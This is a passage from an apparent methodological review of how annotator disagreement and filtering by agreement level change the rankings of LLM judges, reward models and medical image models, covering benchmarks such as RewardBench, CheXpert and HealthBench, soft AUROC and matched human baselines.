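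The judges' order changes more. GPT-4o with the overall instructions is first on all pairs but third on the 375 most disputed, where the judge that is last on all pairs comes first. The gap between those two is only 0.038, which is weak evidence of a true reversal. It is more likely that GPT-4o's lead came from the 125 pairs with the least disagreement and that none of the judges predicts the rest well. Some decline is also unavoidable because the average preference is close to zero when raters are split, which leaves little variation to predict. The correlations don't show how well a person would do on the same pairs, but the matched baseline of He and colleagues addresses this.

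Ties can affect rankings too. Jin and colleagues scored the same models with and without the pairs that raters had labelled as ties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first both times. Qwen2.5-VL-32B beat the 72B version by 1.5 points with ties and trailed by 0.1 without them, a gap too small to count as a reversal. HPSv2, which only produces scores, led InternVL2.5-8B by 3.2 points with ties and trailed by 0.7 without them. But for models that only produce scores, the researchers chose the tie cutoff that gave the highest accuracy, an advantage that models answering in words did not have.

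In *RewardBench 2* (2025), dropping ties could have a much larger effect. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). One of its six subsets, called Ties, contains prompts with several equally correct answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out this subset because it doesn't fit the paper's test format, and keeps the other 1,763 prompts. The 102 missing prompts are 5% of the total, but they determine a sixth of the usual score because each subset counts equally. In principle, leaving them out could reverse the order of two models whose average scores on the other subsets differ by up to 20 points.

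Ties may also distort the ratings of target models. In chatbot arenas, where users vote between two anonymous models, rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that the models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of votes in three arena datasets were draws, and that ignoring them when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 1–3%. Draws were more common on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference. Because each vote comes from one user, a draw does not show disagreement between annotators.

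Annotators can agree on preference pairs that models often get wrong. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three annotators relabelled 50 tasks from the original RewardBench that the top ten models had often failed. The study reports 98% agreement, which suggests that most of those failures were real mistakes.

### How instructions change agreement

Agreement depends on what raters are asked to do as well as on the item, so whether an item meets an inclusion threshold can depend on the instructions. In the pilot rounds for Multimodal RewardBench, some raters marked replies as wrong over details that the image left unclear, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. The share of unanimous judgments about whether a reply was correct rose from 0.61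 to 0.75, and the rate of "non-disagreement" in comparisons between replies rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

An evaluator who kept only unanimous correctness judgments would keep 610 of 1,000 under the old instructions and 750 under the new ones. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so practice or easier items may explain part of the increase. The new instructions also changed the question, so raters who still disagree about the liquid can now give the same label because the detail no longer counts. That suits a test of serious errors, but it would be a poor way to measure how often users notice small ones.

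Discussion can raise agreement as well. The raters for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) first ranked long research reports independently and agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to about 85%. Some may have noticed a mistake, while others may have given in to the majority, as participants often did in Chen and colleagues' experiment on moral dilemmas. An evaluator who reports only the second figure hides how often the raters disagreed at first.

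Strict filtering is also expensive. For questions on specialist knowledge and mathematics, Yasunaga and colleagues paid experts $250 an hour to check whether replies with the right final answer also had sound reasoning. They removed 40% of the samples because the reasoning was flawed. To get 1,144 pairs, they would have needed to check about 1,900 replies. With three experts per reply, that is about 5,700 judgments. Most of this cost comes from requiring correct reasoning, and a stricter agreement rule would add to it.

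### Clear answers on split pairs

When annotators are split, it can seem fairest to mark a model's clear choice as neither right nor wrong, and with a small panel there is good reason not to mark it wrong. If 80% of people prefer reply A, a panel of four will still split two to two about 15% of the time, and a model that picks A will match most people. Some splits also occur because part of the panel missed an error, in which case the model's clear choice may be correct.

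However, neutral marks can hide a consistent bias. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply complies and the other refuses, and raters are evenly split. One judge always picks the complying reply, while the other picks it half the time. Both judges get the same result under neutral marking, although the first would give cautious models no wins. No single choice is clearly wrong, but an evaluator can detect the bias by comparing the judge's choices with the raters' votes across all 100 pairs.

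For reward models, the size of the score gap matters too. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* tests whether a model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Evaluators could adapt this to pairs on which annotators disagree by letting a model favour one reply without penalty, as long as the score gap is smaller than on pairs where annotators agree.

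Another option is to rewrite the prompt to state the preference. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has four replies in different styles for each request, and a new prompt written to suit each reply. For a question about armed robbery, the new prompts include a request for a precise legal definition and one for an explanation at a workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right reply in 69.97% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result for choosing among all four replies was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

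Stating a user's preference can settle disagreements about length, tone and technical detail, the most common kind in Zhang and colleagues' data, but it doesn't determine whether a model should follow that preference or refuse. RMGAP avoids that question by using harmless requests in its safety section and filtering out standard refusals.

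## Evidence from expert panels, mainly in medicine

When a panel of volunteers disagrees, some of them may have misunderstood the task. This is less likely with medical datasets in which several qualified people label every case. Some of these datasets also include answers from other experts who did not help set the reference labels, which lets an evaluator compare models with people without introducing a selection effect.

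### Radiologists and models on chest X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues used 500 test images from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had checked each image for a list of findings, and their majority vote served as the reference. The researchers scored three other radiologists, who had checked the same images, and four general-purpose models (GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini) in each agreement band.

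The clearest reversal is for "Support Devices", meaning hardware such as tubes and pacemakers. The radiologists' figures are averages for the three who were not on the panel.

| Agreement level | Images | F1: radiologists | F1: Gemini 3 | F1: GPT-5.1 | Accuracy: radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | Accuracy: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
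| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The radiologists' F1 score is much higher on images with unanimous labels and slightly lower on those with the most disagreement, but their accuracy is higher in every agreement band.

The two measures conflict because the models report a device in almost every contested image. The panel's majority saw a device in 29 of those 50 images, so always answering "present" would give an F1 of 0.73, above the radiologists' 0.72. Gemini 3 came close to this. Its scores imply that it reported a device in 28 or 29 of those 29 images and in 18 or 19 of the other 21. It also reported a device in about half of the images where all five radiologists saw none.

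The reversal is therefore weak evidence about who reads contested images better. It is also small, given that one image changes accuracy in this band by two percentage points and the three radiologists' F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.04.

Two other findings that the paper reports in detail, an enlarged heart and lung opacity, follow the same pattern. Three findings and two models (Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1) give six comparisons on the most divided images. The model has the higher F1 in four, but the radiologists have the higher accuracy in all six.

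An overall score can hide a gap between a model and experts on clear cases. In identifying an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 has an F1 of 0.66 on all 500 images, close to the radiologists' 0.68. On the 162 images with unanimous labels, its F1 is 0.35, compared with 0.70 for the radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can appear to match experts when it does not.

Much of that gap is due to how rare the condition is, since only six of the 162 images show an enlarged heart. Judging from its scores, Gemini 3 found about four of the six and raised about 13 false alarms. The radiologists were right on 98% of the images and Gemini 3 on 91%, so their lead is probably real, but it looks much larger in F1 than in accuracy.

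The models' ranking also changes with the level of agreement. Averaged over the findings, Gemini 3 beats the older Gemini 2.5 on unanimous images, but Gemini 2.5 is slightly ahead on the most divided ones. The researchers call the second result misleading, which is reasonable if the majority label on a divided image is close to arbitrary. But Gemini 2.5 could also be better at borderline cases, and the averages don't show which explanation is right.

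The same paper reanalyses about 200,000 mammograms, but instead of using a separate group of doctors, the researchers simulated a doctor by drawing answers from the labels that formed the reference. The simulated doctor was more accurate than an AI system by 25 points on disputed images and by 42 points on agreed ones. This is much weaker evidence than the CheXpert results, because the simulated doctor is always right on agreed images by construction.

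### Soft AUROC and soft average precision

An evaluator can also keep every image and score models directly against the experts' votes. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) does this with soft versions of two common measures. Both apply to models that give an image a higher score the more likely a finding is.

Ordinary AUROC is the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. *Average precision* (AP) is based on a ranking of the images from highest to lowest score. For each positive image, precision is the share of positives among the images down to and including that one, and AP is the average of these shares. The soft versions split each image between the two classes. If 60% of the experts see a finding, the image counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative.

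Number the images from the highest score to the lowest, and let pᵢ be the share of experts who see the finding in image i. Then

- Soft AUROC = the sum of pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) over all pairs in which image j ranks above image i, divided by n⁺n⁻
- Soft AP = the sum over all images of pᵢ × (the average p of the top i images), divided by n⁺

Here n⁺ is the sum of the pᵢ and n⁻ is the sum of the (1 − pᵢ). If the experts are unanimous on every image, both formulas give the ordinary measures.

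The soft versions distinguish serious ranking errors from minor ones. Suppose five experts view four images, and all five see a tumour in image A, three in B, two in C and none in D. Model X ranks the images A, C, B, D, and model Y ranks them B, D, A, C. Against the majority labels, each model ranks one negative image above one positive image. X puts C above B, two images on which the experts disagreed, but Y puts D, in which no expert saw a tumour, above A, in which all five did.

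| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Ideal ranking (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Soft AUROC | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| AP | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Soft AP | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

Even an ideal ranking scores below 1 on the soft measures, so a model's soft score can be lower than its ordinary score without the model being any worse. The gap between guessing and an ideal ranking also shrinks. In a large test where every panel of five split three to two, half in each direction, an ideal ranking would have a soft AUROC of about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Elangovan and colleagues argue that soft labels don't solve the problem of distinguishing strong from weak performers on contested items, and this example supports them. Soft measures help most when agreement varies from item to item.

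### Which winners change

Lionetti and colleagues compared four older image-recognition networks on 13 tasks, using two sets of chest X-rays and one of skin lesions. The best network changed in 9 of 26 comparisons, four measured by AUROC and five by AP. Each lead in the table is over the other network in the same row.

| Task and measure | Best on pooled labels (lead) | Best on soft labels (lead) |
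|---|---|---|
| Lesion border, AP | EfficientNet (0.009) | VGG-16 (0.005) |
| Lesion colour, AUROC | EfficientNet (0.015) | VGG-16 (0.002) |
| Lesion colour, AP | EfficientNet (0.004) | VGG-16 (0.012) |
| Collapsed lung (VinDr), AUROC | EfficientNet (0.030) | VGG-16 (0.021) |
| Enlarged heart (CheXpert), AUROC | EfficientNet (0.035) | VGG-16 (0.011) |
| Enlarged heart (CheXpert), AP | EfficientNet (0.038) | VGG-16 (0.011) |
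| Fluid around the lung (CheXpert), AP | ResNet-50 (0.056) | EfficientNet (0.011) |
| Partly collapsed lung (CheXpert), AUROC | ResNet-50 (0.023) | VGG-16 (0.006) |
| Partly collapsed lung (CheXpert), AP | ResNet-50 (0.011) | VGG-16 (0.041) |

Most of the new leads are small, and the researchers didn't test whether they would hold on other images. The lesion results are also less relevant to expert disagreement because students rated those images. But VGG-16 is the new leader in eight of the nine rows, which suggests the pattern isn't just chance. The researchers suggest VGG-16 may be less prone to overfitting majority labels.

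The paper's text overstates some of the changes. It gives three VinDr tasks as examples of soft measures changing the winner, but VGG-16 already led two of them on the pooled labels. The text also places the weakest match between ordinary and soft AUROC, an R² of 0.465, in CheXpert's collapsed-lung task, but the table lists that figure under VinDr. An R² of 1 means that one set of scores predicts the other perfectly. The table is right, since the networks' scores give an R² of about 0.46 for VinDr and 0.92 for CheXpert. Three of the four networks did worse than guessing on the CheXpert version of this task, so their order there means little.

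The ranking of ten models from a public leaderboard also changed. The leader changed in five of ten comparisons, but the old and new leaders were always within 0.01 of each other. When models are this close, the choice between pooled and soft labels can determine which model ranks first, so ranking first is little evidence that a model is better.

The soft measures may also depend less on which experts served on the panel. Lionetti and colleagues repeatedly resampled each image's labels and ranked the networks again. Soft AP gave significantly more stable rankings than ordinary AP in eight of nine tasks, while soft AUROC did so in only three.

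### An early result from image annotation

Well before language models, researchers knew that vote thresholds affect rankings. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski, 2013) tested programs that mark features in images, such as blood vessels in the retina. In one task, 13 people marked the pixels in an aerial photograph that they thought showed cracks in the ground. The researchers then ranked four detectors against references built at different vote thresholds.

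| Raters who must mark a pixel | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 13 | Wavelet classifier | Gaussian filter | Centre-surround | Top-hat |
| 7 of 13 | Wavelet classifier | Centre-surround | Gaussian filter | Top-hat |
| 10 of 13 | Centre-surround | Wavelet classifier | Gaussian filter | Top-hat |

The centre-surround detector rises from third place to first as the threshold becomes stricter. A stricter threshold keeps mainly the most obvious cracks, and this detector's output followed the raters' level of agreement on marked pixels more closely than any other detector's did. The measure averages precision over a range of shares of positive pixels, so the result isn't an artefact of positives becoming rarer, as it could be with F1.

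The strictest reference also produced a ranking that no individual rater's markings produced. Nine of the 13 raters' markings gave the same ranking as the majority vote, and the other four gave the ranking in the first row.

The study covers three other tasks. In two of them, detecting blood vessels and detecting the outlines of objects in photographs, the order of the detectors also varied with the reference, but the winner stayed the same. In the third, detecting landslides in a satellite image, the raters agreed most and the ranking was the same with every reference. Lampert and colleagues say the winners stayed the same partly because they led by wide margins. The only change of winner comes from a single photograph, and only two of its 13 raters were geomorphologists who knew the site.

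### HealthBench and its Consensus subset

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how models respond in 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, such as whether the reply tells the user early on to seek emergency help. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Some are "consensus criteria", which physicians agreed a good reply should meet in a given type of situation. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the Consensus subset as the 3,671 conversations with at least one consensus criterion that earns points.

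This filter applies only to the standards, so physicians can agree that a reply should express uncertainty and still disagree about whether a particular reply does. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases in which they had graded a reply against one of 34 consensus criteria.

Because 94.1% of the cases had only two graders, that figure probably understates how many are contested. If physicians in general were evenly divided on a case, two of them would still give the same grade half the time. When the two graders disagree, there is no majority to score a judge against. HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas leave open how well such a judge does on the cases that divide physicians.

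They did find one clear source of disagreement. For 8,526 of the cases, they could use labels from a separate consensus process in which physicians had classified the kind of uncertainty in each conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

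Physicians disagreed no more often when medicine had no clear answer than when there was no uncertainty, perhaps because they agreed that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed much more often when information was missing.

Requiring both graders to agree would therefore mostly remove conversations with missing context or unclear wording, rather than medical controversies. By the figures in the table, these conversations account for about 59% of the disagreements. But most of them would remain, and their share of the test would fall only from 40% to 36%. The type of uncertainty explains just 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so it poorly predicts which individual cases physicians will disagree on.

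Neither of these papers compares how models rank on the Consensus subset and on the full benchmark. Ravichandran and colleagues, who develop a medical assistant, tested only HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations chosen because leading models did badly on them. The rankings could differ substantially because the Consensus subset omits 27% of the conversations. Even if the remaining conversations kept all their criteria, dropping the others could in principle reverse the order of two models up to about 27 points apart on the full benchmark.

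### Experts judging AI safety research

Experts can also disagree about which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Ten researchers rated 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal independently, discussed their views in pairs and then revised their ratings.

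The label for a pair of proposals isn't a vote. It is the preference of one researcher who reported strong confidence after the discussion and whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues used agreement with researchers outside the discussion pair to check whether these rules produced better labels:

- All preferences before discussion: 53% agreement
- All preferences after discussion: 49%
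- Strong-confidence preferences after discussion: 68%
- The same, with a gap of at least two points: 83% for proposals answering the same question and 79% for proposals answering different questions

Discussion brought researchers closer to colleagues outside their pair only when combined with the confidence filter. With a limit on how often one proposal could appear, the estimate for the final 92 proposal pairs is 77%. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts those two people's labels.

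Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. With margins of about 10 percentage points, the test can't reliably rank most of them. The researchers also split these two models' results by whether the outside researchers agreed with the label:

| Outside researchers | Pairs | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agree with the label | 63 | 64% | 57% |
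| Most disagree | 16 | 56% | 56% |
| Evenly split | 6 | 50% | 83% |
| No clear preference | 7 | 43% | 57% |

Fable 5 leads on pairs where the outside researchers support the label, and Kimi K3 leads where they are evenly split. Fable 5's lead is only about four pairs and Kimi K3's is two, so this isn't evidence that the ranking really reverses.

### Diagnoses and value judgments

The statistical problems in these studies can also occur in alignment evaluations. If a safety judge flags nearly every borderline reply as harmful, it can have a higher F1 than careful people on contested replies, as Gemini 3 did on contested X-rays. Evaluators can check for this by reporting accuracy and the share of items the judge flags. Separate human raters also have the same advantage in alignment evaluations as in medicine.

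A split among radiologists means something different from a split among raters in an alignment evaluation. A patient either has a pacemaker or doesn't, so another scan or the medical record could settle the radiologists' dispute. All five radiologists may be wrong, and a model that contradicts them may be right. No comparable test can settle whether a joke is too cruel, so if raters still disagree once they have the relevant facts and understand the question, their disagreement may be the most accurate answer available.

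Some expert judgments involve both kinds of disagreement. An AI model that classified the discussions in *TASTE* attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal, 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% to researchers giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Rereading can correct a misreading, and experiments could settle much of the disagreement about expectations. Differences in weighting may persist even among researchers who agree on all the facts.

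Soft labels may therefore suit value judgments better than diagnoses. If 60% of radiologists see pneumonia on an X-ray, the patient's chance of having it isn't necessarily 60%, because the radiologists may be making the same mistake. But when a representative panel judges whether a reply is offensive, the share who say it is directly estimates the share of the population that would be offended. A panel of experts can't replace a representative one here, because no training qualifies people to decide what others should find offensive the way medical training qualifies them to read X-rays.

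## Tests of whether results on contested items are an artefact of selection

The CheXpert study avoided the selection effect by scoring three radiologists who were not on the panel. Most evaluators have only one panel, so they need another way to tell whether a judge's apparent lead over people on contested items is real.

### Judges that seem to beat people

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that model judges often seem to match or beat people on items where people disagree, and fall behind on items where people agree. In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each language-inference item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. The table compares two values of Krippendorff's alpha on MNLI-matched.

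| Agreement level | Share of items | Alpha among raters | Alpha between Sonnet and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 5 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Below 4 of 5 | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Sonnet seems as good as a person on all items together. Within agreement bands, it does much worse than a person on unanimous items and better by an even larger margin on the most contested ones.

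The first column compares individual raters with each other, while the second compares Sonnet with the raters' majority label. When five raters split three to two, only 4 of the 10 possible pairs agree, so two random raters match 40% of the time. But a random rater matches the majority 60% of the time, and Sonnet does so 61% of the time. Most of Sonnet's apparent lead in the bottom band therefore comes from comparing it with the majority label, which is easier to match than another rater's label.

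Elangovan and colleagues also showed that a judge with no skill can look good on contested items. They simulated two raters and a third labeller that answered at random. If the two raters disagree on every item, their agreement is zero, so the random labeller's agreement with either rater can't be lower. With two possible answers, the labeller matches each rater about half the time.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found a similar pattern in its dataset, UPHELD. The table shows how often raters and three versions of a judge matched the most common of five ratings.

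| Agreement among raters | Raters | Judge answering yes or no | Judge scoring 1 to 5 | Judge scoring 1 to 5 with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.755 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The yes-or-no judge beats the raters in both contested bands and loses to them in the unanimous one. But the raters' scores are mostly determined by sorting the items by agreement. All five raters must match in the unanimous band, and only three or four can match in the middle band, no matter how careful they are. The study has no held-out rater baseline to correct for this.

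The answer format also matters, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options than with five. The judges that used a five-point scale did worse than the raters in every band.

### A matched human baseline

He and colleagues designed their study to test whether such leads are real. They reanalysed three software-engineering benchmarks, each with the judge that did best in the original study. The summaries describe what a piece of code does, and a commit message is the note a programmer attaches to a change.

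| Benchmark | Items | Raters per item | Judge | An item is contested if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries (Java and Python) | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo | all three scores differ |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 | the highest and lowest scores are at least 2 points apart |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large | fewer than three raters gave the median score |

Contested items make up 3–12% of the code summaries, depending on the criterion and the language, but about half of the commit messages.

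The researchers compared two ways of measuring the gap between people and a judge:

- Raw gap = alpha among raters − alpha between the judge and the pooled label
- Matched gap = alpha between each rater and the median of the others − alpha between the judge and the pooled label

The raw gap has the flaw described above. The matched gap uses the held-out rater baseline, so the person, like the judge, is compared with a pooled label. A positive gap favours people over the judge.

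Changing the baseline can reverse a conclusion even without sorting the items. On code readability, Mistral Large scores 0.28 against the pooled label. It leads by 0.05 if the baseline is the raters' score against each other (0.23), but trails by 0.12 if the baseline is a held-out rater's score against the rest of the panel (0.40). With 124 items, the 0.12 deficit is not statistically significant. Under the held-out baseline, people lead in all nine overall comparisons across the three benchmarks, by 0.03 to 0.30.

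The method needs a large enough panel. With three raters, each held-out rater is compared with the median of only two others, which is barely more stable than a single rating. He and colleagues therefore don't rely on the matched gap alone for code summaries.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, excluded each rater in turn and counted how often the model was at least as close to the remaining raters as the excluded person was. A model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters, and at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. This seems more favourable to model judges than the results of He and colleagues, but the test allows a model to pass while being slightly worse than a person, because models are cheaper.

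Judges sometimes beat a matched baseline on a whole sample. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images. The judge's scores correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four, while each person's scores correlated at 0.59–0.66 with the average of the other three.

Two details of the design favour the judge. An average of four ratings is steadier than an average of three, which adds roughly 0.02 to the judge's correlation here. The researchers also chose equal numbers of images at each judge score to cover the full scale, which can raise the correlation by spreading the judge's scores more widely than in an ordinary sample.

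A matched baseline also depends on whose ratings it uses. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so they were not just noise, but the experts predicted them no better than the judge did. Using a held-out crowdworker as the baseline would show how well a person agrees with that panel, but not whether the panel's standards are right.

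### Putting a human in the judge's place

Matching the target doesn't remove the selection effect. Suppose five raters answer a yes-or-no question and split three to two. Holding out one of the two in the minority leaves the others three to one against that person, and holding out one of the three in the majority leaves the others tied. If a coin toss settles ties, a held-out rater matches the rest only 30% of the time.

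The 30% figure follows from the three-to-two split, regardless of the raters' ability. If 70% of all possible raters would answer "yes", a sixth rater drawn from the same population would match the panel's majority 58% of the time. The sixth rater would appear to score 28 points higher than the first five despite being no better than them.

He and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They held out one rater to act as the judge and used the remaining raters to sort the items and provide the human baseline. If the held-out rater also seems to beat the human baseline, a model's lead over that baseline is no evidence that the model is better than a person.

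The test explains GPT-4-turbo's most notable leads on code summaries, which concern whether a summary covers the important content.

| Lead over the human baseline on contested summaries | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, original bands | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| A person in the judge's place | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries as that person | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A person's lead in the test is about as large as GPT-4-turbo's lead in the original bands. However, the two rows use different sets of summaries, because all three raters had to disagree in the original bands and only the two remaining raters had to disagree in the test.

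The last row is the fairer comparison, and it shows the person doing better than GPT-4-turbo by 0.22 in Java and 0.09 in Python. The original Java result is also based on only 23 summaries, compared with 68 in Python.

### Separate raters for sorting and scoring

Each commit message has six raters, so He and colleagues could run a second test by dividing the panel into two groups of three. They used one group's ratings to sort the messages into bands, and the other group's ratings as the human baseline and the labels for scoring GPT-4. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first group.

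Annotators separately rated how well each message described *what* had changed and how well it explained *why*. GPT-4 seemed to beat people on the 200 messages with contested "why" ratings.

| Comparison | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.24 |
| Matched, with a held-out rater | 0.06 |
| Matched, with separate raters for sorting and scoring | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 and a held-out rater, both scored against the other five | −0.04 |

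A matched baseline removes about three-quarters of the lead, and separating the two groups of raters removes half of the rest. In the last row, the other five raters also sort the messages, so GPT-4 and the held-out person have the same target. The person is slightly ahead, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of 0.12 for the person to a lead of 0.03 for GPT-4.

One comparison still favours GPT-4, which agrees with individual raters slightly more than they agree with each other, a statistically significant difference of 0.07. This comparison removes the problem of pooling, but it still measures agreement among raters on messages chosen because those raters disagreed.

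GPT-4 had no such lead on "what" ratings. On the 180 contested messages, it scored 0.15 and a held-out person scored 0.34.

Selection also inflates human agreement on unanimous items. If an item enters the top band only when all six raters agree, each rater is certain to match the others. When He and colleagues used five raters to sort the items and scored the sixth, human agreement in the top band fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly worse. On code readability, the same change reduced Mistral Large's deficit in the top band from 0.27 to 0.13, and the remaining deficit was not significant.

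The pattern in *Beyond Correlation* is partly an artefact of sorting items by human agreement. Sorting lowers the human score where people disagree and raises it where they agree, so a judge of constant quality would seem to improve relative to people as agreement falls.

Contested items can still be harder to judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people and 13 models classify 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies. The models disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided the people. The models' answers played no part in sorting the texts, so the selection effect can't explain this pattern. Clearer instructions also increased agreement, which suggests some of the disagreement came from ambiguous rules.

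### Reversals between judges

These controls undermine the claim that judges surpass people on contested items. They don't show that every judge is worse than a person, and they provide little evidence about which of two judges is better. When items are sorted by rater agreement, the selection effect lowers the human baseline but not either judge's score, because the judges' outputs don't affect the sorting and both judges are scored against the same labels.

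He and colleagues also tested three newer models, so the judges can be compared. The table shows their agreement with the pooled label on two criteria for code summaries.

| Criterion and band | Items | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content, Java** | | | | |
| Unanimous | 305 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Two of three agree | 266 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| All three differ | 23 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
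| **Content, Python** | | | | |
| Unanimous | 183 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Two of three agree | 318 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| All three differ | 68 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| **Fluency, Java** | | | | |
| Unanimous | 286 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Two of three agree | 278 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| All three differ | 30 | −0.43 | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| **Fluency, Python** | | | | |
| Unanimous | 169 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
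| Two of three agree | 342 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| All three differ | 58 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

On the content of Java summaries, GPT-5.5 ranks last on unanimous items but first on contested ones. There are only 23 contested items, so its lead of 0.14 over Claude Opus 4.8 on them could easily be chance. The reversal also does not appear in Python, where GPT-5.5 ranks last at every level of agreement.

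The fluency results are harder to dismiss because GPT-5.5 goes from last to first in both languages, and two reversals in the same direction are better evidence than one. But the contested bands are small, and He and colleagues didn't test the differences between these three models within a band.

Even so, the reversal may not mean that GPT-5.5 is better at judging difficult summaries. When three raters give three different scores on a scale from 1 to 5, the median can only be 2, 3 or 4, so a judge that gives a 5 is always wrong. Two judges that ignore the summaries can therefore reverse order. If one always gives a 5 and the other always gives a 4, the first is right when all three raters give a 5, and the second is right when they give 3, 4 and 5.

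GPT-5.5 might be stricter about fluency than the other two models. An evaluator could check this by comparing the models' average scores. Using separate raters for sorting and scoring would also help, because the scoring raters' median could then be any score.

The choice of reference can also change the order of judges. For the relevance of news summaries, *Beyond Correlation* reports rank correlations on the 19% of items where all three experts gave different scores. Mistral Large led with 0.42 against the median rating, and Sonnet led with 0.22 against a single expert. The appendix reports different results for the same single-expert comparison, with G-Eval leading at 0.31. The gaps between first and second place are only 0.02 or 0.03, and the researchers say that they didn't design the tests to rank judges. The changes of leader are a reason not to use small differences on contested items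 to decide which judge is best.

### Skewed scores on unanimous items

Unanimous items can produce misleading rankings as well. On the 85 commit messages with unanimous "why" ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.30, GPT-5.5 scored 0.04 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored −0.03. On the 200 contested messages, they scored 0.50, 0.55 and 0.56, respectively. Gemini drops from first to last, and all three models seem to do much better where people disagree.

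He and colleagues attribute the low scores on unanimous messages to skewed ratings. When nearly all items have the same label, much agreement is expected by chance, so alpha can be low even when observed agreement is high. *Beyond Correlation* has an example from a set of human preferences between two chatbots. Raters preferred the same chatbot in 24 of 26 unanimous comparisons. Sonnet chose that chatbot every time, so it matched the raters on 92% of comparisons, but its alpha was −0.02.

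A few items can determine which judge ranks first. Suppose raters give 82 of 85 messages a low score and the other three a high score. The first judge gives all 85 a low score. The second correctly gives those three a high score but wrongly gives three others a high score too.

| | Matches | Plain agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 82 of 85 | 96% | −0.01 |
| Second judge | 82 of 85 | 96% | 0.65 |

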